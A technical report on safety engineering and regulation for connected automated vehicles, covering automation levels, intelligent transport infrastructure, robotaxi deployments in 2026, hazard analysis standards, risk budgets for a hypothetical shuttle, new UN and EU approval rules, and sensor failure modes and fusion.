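# Safety of connected autonomous vehicles: designing, supervising and validating the driving system within intelligent transport systems

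## Connected automated vehicles and the transport system around them

A connected automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for all or part of a trip and exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or the company that runs it. As of December 2026, these vehicles carry paying passengers, with nobody at the wheel, in cities in the United States, China and the Gulf. Their safety depends on their own sensors, computers and brakes, and can also depend on traffic signals, road-works notices, radio networks and control rooms. Engineers call these surroundings an intelligent transport system (ITS), meaning the roadside equipment, networks and control centres that monitor and manage traffic and inform road users.

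Journalists and companies often write "autonomous" or "self-driving". SAE International, the engineering society behind the standard vocabulary, advises against both words and uses "automated".

### What the automation does, and within what limits

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The definitions are based on the driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task excludes choosing a destination or departure time. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the technically equivalent ISO edition, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that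 can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment.

At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while a human driver watches the road and does the rest. The term ADS applies from Level 3 upward. At Level 3 the ADS performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over, and the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after it signals for a takeover. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi or shuttle, works only under stated conditions but needs no person on standby, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system works without those conditions.

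People often misunderstand two details of the scheme. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 4 in a car park. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to each party, regardless of what they do in practice, so someone who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver.

The stated conditions are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which engineers designed the ADS. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, adds time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. An ODD can shrink after launch. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways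 after some of them had entered closed lanes and construction zones (Walford, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, 2026). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, then suspended highway driving in all 15 of its US markets, while continuing service on ordinary city streets, and issued a software recall covering more than 4,400 vehicles.

When the vehicle leaves its ODD or part of the vehicle fails, a fallback takes over. It is meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which iTeh Standards defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has failed, that may mean stopping in the lane, pulling on to the shoulder or driving back to the depot. A total loss of power could disable the ADS, so the taxonomy includes a separate vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop along its path.

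UN texts call this a "mitigated risk condition". Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, which could be in the nearest parking spot or in its current lane. The guidance is part of work on common international rules, not yet in force, that would require manufacturers to show that an ADS poses no unreasonable risk and to keep monitoring it on the road (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft, numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July 2026, and governments that apply the underlying treaty have six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the draft fails. The terminology may also change, because SAE and ISO are preparing a successor to the standard on automation levels, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project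 page of the German standards body DIN.

### From sensors to wheels

An ADS works as a loop that begins with its sensors: cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), a satellite receiver, and instruments that measure the vehicle's own motion. Perception software turns their output into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable type, such as cyclist or van. Localisation software matches the sensor data against a stored map closely enough to place the vehicle in a particular lane. Planning software uses the objects and the vehicle's position to predict how other road users will move and to compute a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Motion control converts that plan into a steering angle, a motor torque and a brake pressure, which the actuators apply. As the vehicle moves, the sensors take new measurements, and the loop repeats many times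 a second.

The driving stack is the chain of perception, localisation, planning and motion control. Some developers replace most of this stack with an end-to-end model, a single learned model that turns sensor data into a driving path or commands, but the vehicle still runs the same loop of sensing, deciding and acting.

Whether systems outside the vehicle can help with a driving task depends on how quickly it must be done. The European Commission distinguishes operational functions, which act over milliseconds, from tactical functions, which act over seconds. Braking for a sudden hazard is operational, while choosing a lane or judging a gap in traffic is tactical. Trip planning is slower still. Mobile networks add delay and sometimes drop out, so they suit the slower decisions, and the vehicle itself should handle anything that has to happen within milliseconds.

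The onboard supervisor checks the driving stack while it runs and can overrule it. It is connected close to the actuators and receives the planned path, fault signals from the computers and, in many designs, its own sensor data. If the planned path would take the vehicle into an obstacle, or if no plan arrives, the supervisor can block the command and begin stopping the vehicle.

Remote assistance works at the planning level, where a person elsewhere gives information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. Under the Commission's 2022 text, this person may request a stop, change the itinerary, or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive. Remote driving, in which a person elsewhere performs the driving task over a network, would work at the lower level of motion control and add the network's delay to the fastest part of the control loop.

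Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the exchange of radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. The driving system can use these messages in perception, to add objects that the vehicle's own sensors cannot detect, and in planning, to account for when a traffic light will change.

### The parts of an intelligent transport system

Six parts of an ITS matter most to an automated vehicle. Not every city has all six, and the data in the table can be transmitted only where the equipment at both ends is installed and maintained.

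| Part | What it is | Data to the vehicle | Data from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal controller | The cabinet at a junction that switches the lights | Current colour for each lane and expected time of the next change | Notice of approach; for buses, a request for priority |
| Roadside unit | A radio on a pole or gantry | Signal data, junction layout, local warnings; with a camera attached, positions of people behind obstacles | Position, speed and heading |
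| Traffic management centre | The control room of a city or road authority | Speed limits, closures, incidents, diversions | Travel times and hazards, often by way of the fleet's operator |
| Road-works data service | A register of current and planned works | Place, time and closed lanes | Reports that the layout on the street differs from the register |
| Fleet operations centre | The operating company's control room | Trips, map and software updates, answers from remote staff | Position, battery charge, faults, camera images, requests for help |
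| Certificate authority | An organisation that issues digital credentials | Certificates for signing V2X messages, and lists of certificates no longer valid | Requests for new certificates; reports of suspicious messages |

A signal controller rarely communicates directly with a vehicle. It sends data either through a roadside unit over short-range radio, or through a central server and the mobile network, which is slower but reaches further.

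According to iTeh Standards, the fleet operations centre checks that each vehicle is ready for service, switches the ADS on and off at the start and end of a shift, authorises trips, summons remote assistance, arranges repairs, and answers to police and emergency services on the vehicle's behalf.

The company responsible for the vehicle owns the fleet operations centre, but public authorities usually own the signals, the roadside units and the road-works register. These authorities have their own budgets and maintenance schedules, and may have no contract with the fleet. A register can list a lane as closed after the crew has left, or as open when the cones are already out. A manufacturer that bases its safety argument on such data has to account for times when the data are late, wrong or missing. The Commission's approval form requires manufacturers to describe the functions outside the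 vehicle, including any backend and roadside infrastructure that the ADS needs.

### Automated, connected, or both

Automation and connection are separate properties. An ADS can drive a car using only the car's own sensors and a stored map, without exchanging any data while it drives. Human-driven vehicles can also be connected. A car may receive a radio warning of a stopped lorry around the bend, and a city bus may request a green light. SAE's taxonomy excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver, so warnings alone do not raise a car above Level 0.

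A vehicle with an ADS and a data link is both connected and automated, but "connected" can refer to two different links. One is V2X, which brings in information about the road. The other is the mobile data link between a vehicle and its operator, which a robotaxi still has even if it uses no data from roadside transmitters. A claim that "connectivity" makes automated driving safer therefore means little unless it is clear which link is meant.

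### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. By December, Walford counted 15 markets. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses data from California's public utilities regulator, which show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Ride counts therefore understate exposure, since an empty car can hit a pedestrian as easily as a full one. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and relays a report from unnamed sources that the company wants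 8,000 by the end of 2026.

Motional, a company backed by Hyundai, began a much smaller American service on 2 December, offering driverless rides in Las Vegas through Uber's app. Supervised trials there had begun in 2022.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). Its vehicles drove about 34 million km in automated mode in the third quarter and had passed 390 million km in total by the end of October, according to Baidu's quarterly results, as reported in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Baidu also reported a presence in 30 cities, but not all of them have driverless services, and the company is still testing in London and Hong Kong. Its rival Pony.ai reported 2,768 robotaxis worldwide at the end of September. Pony.ai runs fully driverless commercial services in Beijing, Shanghai,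 Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and its area in Guangzhou exceeds 1,000 square kilometres.

All these services need a mobile link to their operator, at least to receive trips. Operators also employ people to help vehicles that get stuck, and Stumpf says Waymo must add teleoperators, among other things, as it grows. Where remote staff only advise, a lost connection may strand a vehicle or delay a passenger, but it should not affect steering or braking.

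Robotaxis appear to rely little on V2X, though the evidence is indirect because operators seldom publish whether their cars receive signal data by radio. Most American junctions have no transmitter, so a company that serves 15 US markets must have an ADS that can read traffic lights with cameras. Chinese cities have equipped more of their roads, and fleets there may use V2X more. Yet Pony.ai is testing the hardware and driving stack of its current robotaxis in Luxembourg, and Apollo Go runs driverless cars in Dubai, which would be difficult if either system depended on the roadside equipment of its home cities. Most likely, V2X supplements the sensors where it exists. Better road data might help with problems like those Waymo had on freeways, but Walford does not report whether the cars lacked data on the closures or had the data and drove in anyway.

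### An illustrative shuttle

A hypothetical driverless shuttle illustrates the quantities on which such a vehicle's safety depends. It carries passengers on a fixed urban route at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and has a V2X radio and a mobile link to its operator. The route has a junction with traffic signals and, further on, a pedestrian crossing hidden behind parked vans.

The shuttle takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² in an emergency. At 13.9 m/s, it covers 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.9 m before the brakes act and another 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) = 16.1 m while braking, so it needs 23 m to stop. It cannot stop in time for a person who steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead, however quickly the software recognises them. To avoid hitting them, the shuttle has to be going more slowly by then or have information about the person sooner.

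Such hidden-pedestrian situations come up once every 10 km on average, and the shuttle may fail in at most 2.5 of every 10 million of them. This allows at most one failure per 40 million km. At its third-quarter pace, the whole Apollo Go fleet would take about three and a half months to drive that far.

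## Setting the safety requirements

A safety requirement states what a vehicle must do, under which conditions and how reliably. The requirement already set for the illustrative shuttle is that it may fail in at most 2.5 of every 10 million hidden-pedestrian situations. To set such a number, engineers describe the ODD, look for hazards, rate them, decide how much risk may remain, and divide that risk among the parts of the driving stack. The manufacturer must then defend the result to a regulator, and regulators differ on how much of it should be numerical.

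### Describing the ODD and finding hazards

The ODD description comes first because it determines what the vehicle can encounter. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the draft UN rules require manufacturers to state geographic limits and lighting as well as roads, speeds, weather and traffic. For the shuttle, "urban streets in fair weather" would be too vague. Its engineers need to know whether vans may park right up to the crossing, whether the service runs after dark, and how much rain it must tolerate.

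Next, engineers list hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason, drifting out of the lane or failing to brake for a pedestrian. The same behaviour can have very different causes, and no single method finds them all, so engineers combine several methods, most of them from documents published by the standards body ISO.

| Method or document | Current edition | What it catches | Why the shuttle might not brake |
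|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 (a third is in preparation) | Faults in electronics and software | A short circuit resets the computer that sends brake commands |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm without any fault | Low sun washes out the camera image and perception misses the person |
| STPA | Handbook, 2018 | Unsafe interactions between parts that work as designed | A roadside camera reports no pedestrians but covers only one pavement |
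| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Weaknesses of AI components | The training images contain too few people with umbrellas |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Gaps between the other analyses of an automated vehicle | Each team assumed that another had dealt with the hidden crossing |

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, engineers turn the hazard into a safety goal, here "the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian in its path", and trace which broken wires, failed chips or software bugs could violate it. They then add safeguards, such as a second power supply or a processor that checks another's results. This method works well for brakes and computers because engineers can write down exactly what these parts should do, but it does not help when a shuttle does everything its designers specified and still hits someone.

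ISO 21448 fills that gap by addressing the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise its iterative procedure in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Engineers specify the system and identify hazardous behaviours, setting one aside only if each resulting hazard is harmless or generally controllable. They then look for insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the specification or its implementation, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. For the shuttle, the insufficiency might be poor camera contrast against low sun, and the triggering condition a person in a pale coat stepping out between white vans at sunset. If the risk is too high, the engineers change the design or restrict its use, for example by lowering the approach speed, and repeat the process. Once the design looks acceptable,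 they test it in known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones, partly through long-term fleet driving. They also look for hazards outside the ODD, since fog can develop during a trip.

EU law makes the same distinction. In its 2022 regulation, the European Commission uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without a system fault, including missed detections, shadows, rain and foreseeable misuse.

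STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts draw a diagram showing which people and components control which others, and what information they use to do so. For every command, they ask what happens if it is missing, if it comes when it should not, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. In the roadside camera example, the camera's report is correct and the planning software follows its rules, but danger arises because the planner treats "no pedestrians seen" as "no pedestrians present". The analysis leads to a new requirement that the message must include the area the camera covers, and the planner must treat everything else as unknown. STPA gives no probabilities, and it can miss an interaction that the analysts left out of their diagram.

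ISO/PAS 8800 extends the fault and SOTIF analyses to AI components, with requirements for training data, model performance and monitoring after release. ISO/TS 5083 covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles as a whole and helps developers combine the separate analyses into one argument. Neither is a full international standard, which would need broader agreement. ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 cover deliberate attacks separately.

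### Rating the hazard

ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure, or how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, runs up to E4, for situations that arise on almost every drive. Controllability runs up to C3, where fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm.

The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard lists the combinations in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same result: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For sums below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

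"Shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian" rates S3 for severity, because a person hit at 50 km/h may die. It rates E4 for exposure, because the shuttle meets a hidden pedestrian every 10 km on average, or several times in a working day. It rates C3 for controllability, because nobody on board can take over and a person who has just stepped out can rarely jump clear. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. If the situation came up only about once a month, exposure would fall to E3 and the result to ASIL C.

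The rating determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check everything that could violate the safety goal. ASIL D also sets a target for random hardware failures, which should violate the goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. The scale is less useful for comparing hazards in a driverless vehicle because no driver can correct a mistake. Most serious hazards therefore rate C3 and differ only in severity and exposure.

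### From a risk target to a budget

Engineers need an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk at which they regard the vehicle as safe enough, because an ASIL does not limit how often a fully working system may overlook a person. ISO 21448 recognises several ways to justify this criterion. Under a positive risk balance, the system must prevent more harm than it causes. Under the French principle GAMAB, it must be at least as good overall as comparable existing systems. Developers can also compare the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group, or reduce the risk until further measures would be out of proportion to the benefit. These methods can give different numbers for the same vehicle, so the manufacturer has to say which it used.

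The standard's worked example concerns automatic emergency braking that activates for no reason and causes a rear-end collision. Betschinske and colleagues set out the calculation:

B = M ÷ A

M is the distance all vehicles drive in a year, A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year, and B is the average distance between collisions. Where the statistics are uncertain, analysts take the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, which makes B longer and the target harder to meet. They can then apply a safety factor greater than 1.

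The same method can produce the shuttle's target. Suppose human-driven minibuses on comparable streets cover 5 billion km a year and have 1,000 serious collisions. B is then 5 million km, and a safety factor of 2 gives the shuttle at most one serious collision per 10 million km. All of these numbers are invented. The budget for hidden pedestrians follows in three steps:

1. The limit for all hazards together is 1 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 10 million per km.
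2. A quarter of that goes to hidden pedestrians: 0.25 in 10 million per km, or one serious collision per 40 million km.
3. The shuttle meets 0.1 such situations per km, so the limit per situation is 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5 in 10 million.

The calculation treats every failure as a serious collision, which is cautious because some pedestrians would stop in time or suffer only minor injuries. The choice of a quarter is a judgement, and the remaining three quarters must cover all other hazards, including collisions at the signalised junction and falls by standing passengers when the shuttle brakes hard.

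Reducing one of these hazards can also increase another. If engineers make perception react to weaker evidence, the shuttle will miss fewer pedestrians but brake more often for shadows and plastic bags, and each false alarm may injure a passenger or cause a rear-end collision. A requirement to brake for pedestrians therefore needs a matching limit on unnecessary braking.

The last step is to divide the budget among the parts of the stack. Perception, planning and braking must all work for the shuttle to stop, so their failure rates add up. For example, the 2.5 could be split into 1.5 for perception and localisation, 0.6 for planning, and 0.4 for motion control and the brakes. The 0.5 s reaction time needs to be divided too, because a correct detection that arrives too late is still a failure.

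A second safeguard can relax the requirement on the stack. If the onboard supervisor misses only one in 1,000 of the stack's failures, and the two fail independently, the stack could fail in 2.5 of every 10,000 situations and the shuttle would still meet its target. But if road spray blinds both of them in one situation in a million, that common-cause failure alone would occur at four times the rate the target allows.

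Random hardware failures take up very little of the risk budget. At a steady 50 km/h, the shuttle needs 800,000 hours to drive 40 million km. The ASIL D target of one violation in 100 million hours is 125 times stricter than one in 800,000. The gap is narrower on a real urban route because the shuttle drives more slowly, but most of the budget is still left for cases in which nothing has broken. A manufacturer that concentrated on ISO 26262 would spend its effort on the smaller part of this risk.

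### The safety case

The manufacturer presents all this in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The case consists of claims, the reasoning that supports them, and the evidence for that reasoning.

For the shuttle, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on its route. A supporting claim would be that it meets the limit of 2.5 in 10 million for hidden pedestrians. Evidence for that could include a survey of how often such situations occur, the fault analysis of the brakes and computers, and perception test results for each kind of weather and light. A reviewer can then look for the weakest evidence, such as a survey done in the school holidays, when fewer children cross.

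The case also has to state its assumptions, because they can become false after launch. If the city adds parking bays and the rate of hidden-pedestrian situations doubles to 0.2 per km, the limit per situation halves to 1.25 in 10 million. The manufacturer would then need better evidence or a slower shuttle, even though the vehicle has not changed.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26

The safety case is central to two new sets of international rules. On 24 June 2026, governments at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two have largely the same technical content but different legal effects. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. A GTR is a template that each country can write into its own law, as Inside Global Tech's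 *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online catalogue of vehicle regulations.

GTR No. 26 entered the UN's global registry on the day of the vote. Twelve parties supported it, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

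Sources differ on when No. 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, published after the vote, reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month. Under the United Nations depositary notice, which governs the legal process, the regulation can take effect only when the objection period ends, at the end of January 2027. Even after adoption, it will not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

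The rules put much of the burden on the manufacturer's organisation. It must run a safety management system, a set of documented processes for finding and controlling risks from development to the end of the vehicle's life. Sidley notes that the draft calls for periodic independent audits, both internal and external. Under draft guidance catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, an approval authority would check, among other things, who is responsible for safety decisions and whether those people are competent to make them. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that its simulations are credible. After launch, it must report safety events.

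The behavioural requirements are general. One states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Others require the ADS to detect and respond to relevant objects, obey traffic law, and reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. None of them specifies a detection distance, a braking time or a maximum collision rate. In March 2026, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told governments that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

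The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This may be stricter than the EU's definition of unreasonable risk, under which the ADS must not raise the overall risk compared with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. Collision statistics for manually driven vehicles include collisions involving drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so an ADS could beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person. The shuttle's target comes from such statistics, so it would need an explanation of how it relates to careful driving. Draft guidance from GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers define the benchmark using a model driver, a set of expected behaviours, population data or a combination of these, and gives no preference to any of them.

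Some definitions are still open. The organisation Sentient Futures has proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already lists animal behaviours alongside those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the proposed change would require an ADS to respond to insects.

### Approval in the EU and the United States

The EU already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles. Its 2022 regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, as well as automated valet parking. An authority must approve the vehicle type before sale, and manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under the small-series scheme. The shuttle would fall under that limit.

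In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for the limit to be lifted, starting with valet parking. It also redefined operational and tactical functions by what they do instead of by timescales of milliseconds and seconds. Its new annex on parking is much more specific than the UN rules. The annex caps speed at 30 km/h, requires the system to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in or crossing the vehicle's path, and prescribes tests with objects behind curves and on ramps. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria.

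The annex still lets the manufacturer specify the "smallest relevant object" for these tests, which it defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Taken literally, this definition could allow an easier test for a system that cannot detect a small child than for one that can, unless the authority demands more.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without government approval before sale. These standards must by law be objective, and none yet covers how an ADS drives. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator began work in March 2026 on performance requirements for ADS, which it expects to turn into one or more binding standards. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*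 (2026) presents the effort as a response to mishaps on the road.

A shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards that assume a driver. NHTSA now grants exemptions on terms it can revise as the vehicle's capabilities and ODD change. It has also proposed removing some requirements, such as those for windscreen wipers and a gear display, for vehicles without manual controls.

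The US vote for GTR No. 26 does not change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start a process to adopt all or part of a GTR, or give written reasons if it cannot. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. A safety case whose content varies by manufacturer would fit poorly with a law that requires objective standards. One planned US rule, according to Sidley, would instead require driverless vehicles to detect test cylinders. A laboratory can check this quickly, but the test reveals little about how the vehicle treats a child between two parked vans.

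### Can anyone specify learned perception?

Engineers can completely specify a brake by its force, response time and operating temperatures, but nobody can describe what a pedestrian looks like as completely. Developers instead train a model on labelled images, which become the real specification, with gaps that nobody has listed. Some engineers conclude that the usual method of writing a requirement and then checking the software against it does not work for learned perception.

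A safety requirement can specify the result a model must achieve without describing how the model reaches it. For a shuttle, one requirement could be: "detect an adult who is at least half visible, at up to 30 m, within 0.2 s, in daylight, darkness and rain". Other requirements can cover the training data, such as minimum numbers of wheelchair users and people carrying large objects. ISO/PAS 8800 follows this approach. Engineers can test whether these requirements are met and use failed tests to identify what to fix.

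The list of conditions will never be complete, which is why ISO 21448 also requires a search for unknown scenarios. The detection rate per image is also a poor guide to the rate per encounter. If a model misses people in 1% of images at random, it is almost certain to detect a person who appears in 20 of them, but if it misses people in dark coats against dark vans, it may miss the same person in all 20. The requirement should therefore apply to the whole encounter, although this makes a limit of 1.5 failures in 10 million far harder to demonstrate.

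End-to-end models add another problem because they may have no separate detection output to measure. In an October 2026 paper for the UN group, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan said that such a model's decisions are hard to understand, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan wants governments to identify the issues before deciding whether these systems need separate requirements. The Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, models and changes, which it argues would avoid AI-specific product tests and the need to reapprove every model update. However, a company can follow a sound process and still produce a model that fails to detect people, and the model's behaviour is most likely to change when it is updated. An audit can therefore supplement vehicle tests but is a poor substitute for them.

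The requirement "the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian in its path" means the same whether the software has ten modules or one. With an end-to-end model, engineers can keep that requirement and its budget, but they can no longer divide the budget between perception and planning and check each share separately.

### Is a safety case without thresholds too lenient?

OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, favour the UN approach and told WP.29 that it ensures a high level of safety and leaves room for innovation. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. Their preference is reasonable because a single threshold would suit neither a 50 km/h shuttle nor a motorway lorry, and developers can tune a system to pass a fixed set of tests. A maximum rate of fatal collisions would avoid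 both problems, but no authority could verify before launch that a system met it.

The risk is that the manufacturer chooses the benchmark, the method and much of the evidence. The assessment rules also have gaps: a British paper of September 2026, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because a manufacturer could take a weak case to the least demanding authority and then sell the vehicle in other countries that apply the regulation. When Switzerland asked about the rules on authorities' competence, the United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants an approval, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

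China told the same UN working group that its national rules would build on the GTR draft with additional and more detailed provisions, and the EU has similarly added detail for valet parking. It is not yet known whether No. 185 is too lenient in practice, because no authority can grant an approval under it until it enters into force.

A better rule would require manufacturers to set numerical safety targets but let them choose the values. The shuttle's manufacturer would have to commit in its safety case to a limit of 2.5 failures in 10 million situations, explain where the figure comes from, and state the assumption of 0.1 situations per km. An authority could reject the limit as too high, and fleet data could later show that the shuttle had exceeded it. Governments could discuss such a rule in the workshop on applying No. 185 and GTR No. 26, which is chaired by Canada, France and Japan,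 first met on 15 October 2026, and can propose amendments.

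## Designing perception and localisation

To choose sensors for the shuttle, engineers have to turn the requirement "the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian in its path" into figures for how far ahead and how quickly perception must detect the person. They also have to set a limit for localisation, based on how wrong the estimated position can be before the vehicle might leave its lane.

### From stopping distance to sensing range

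During the reaction time t, the vehicle keeps its speed v and covers v × t. It then brakes at a constant rate a, which takes v ÷ a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v ÷ 2, so it covers another v² ÷ (2 × a). The total stopping distance is:

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

At 6 m/s², this gives the shuttle's stopping distance of 23 m. On a wet road the shuttle may manage only 4 m/s², which would lengthen the stop to 6.9 + 24.1 = 31 m. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) puts the physical limit on a dry road at 7.06 m/s², for a friction coefficient of about 0.72, so better brakes would shorten the shuttle's 23 m stop by at most 2.4 m.

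The sample requirement for the shuttle was to detect a half-visible adult at up to 30 m. That range leaves a margin of 7 m on a dry road but is 1 m too short in rain. The manufacturer could require a longer range, such as 40 m, or make the shuttle drive more slowly in the wet.

Latency also reduces the margin, by 1.4 m for every 0.1 s. Suppose a lidar scans ten times a second and the tracking software waits for three detections in a row before reporting an object, to avoid braking for noise. The third detection comes 0.2 s after the first, which takes up all the time the sample requirement allows for detection. If a busy computer adds another 0.3 s on a wet day, the stopping distance grows to 35 m.

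A longer-range sensor makes no difference when a person steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead. The shuttle hits them at about 35 km/h on a dry road and 41 km/h on a wet one. Mounting sensors on the front corners lets the shuttle detect the person slightly earlier, but it still needs a lower approach speed or a warning by radio.

### How each sensor fails

| Sensor | Strengths | Typical failures | Possible effect at the crossing |
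|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, texture and fine detail | Glare, darkness, fog and dirt; a single image gives only an estimate of distance | A dark coat blends into a dark van at dusk |
| Lidar | Distance and shape, by day or night | Rain, fog and snow scatter the pulses; few points land on distant objects | Spray looks like an obstacle, or hides one |
| Radar | Distance and relative speed in most weather | Coarse angular detail; reflections produce ghost objects | The van's strong echo drowns out the person's weak one |

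Only cameras can distinguish a red light from a green one, and they keep more detail than lidar at long range, as *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. But ordinary cameras degrade severely in low light and fog, according to *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026), which examines short-wave infrared cameras as a remedy. Lidar hardly depends on lighting. However, precipitation shortens its range and creates false returns, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes.

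Radar copes best with bad weather. In *RADE-Net* (2026), a radar-only detector beat lidar and camera-lidar models in almost every category of adverse weather, but lost to them in normal weather. However, the radar models also scored better in fog and snow than in normal weather, which the paper attributes to labelled objects in the test data being distributed differently across weather types and distances. Comparing sensors within one kind of weather is therefore safer than comparing them across several.

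The main argument for combining the three sensors is that they mostly fail for different reasons. Some causes still affect more than one sensor. Mud can cover a camera and a lidar that share a housing, heavy spray degrades both, and an attacker may be able to feed false signals to several sensors.

### What fusion can hide

Fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. In early fusion, software merges the raw measurements before any detector runs, for example by attaching lidar distances to camera pixels. This preserves weak evidence. A faint outline and a few lidar points may together reveal a child whom neither sensor would detect alone. But early fusion also hides alignment errors. If a knock turns the camera by one degree, the distances at 30 m land half a metre to one side, and the system has no separate camera or lidar result to expose the mistake.

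In feature-level fusion, a network for each sensor extracts intermediate patterns, and another network merges them, often on an overhead grid. With this method, it is hard to tell which sensor has failed. *RAF* (2026) tested feature-level fusion of cameras, lidar and radar using average precision, a standard detection score on which 100 is perfect. Adding lidar to one camera-radar detector raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4 in a test that included adverse weather. Adding a camera to a lidar-radar detector helped in normal weather but lowered its 3D score in five of seven weather conditions, apparently because the obscured images acted as noise. When the software weighted each sensor by its estimated reliability, the score fell in only two of the seven.

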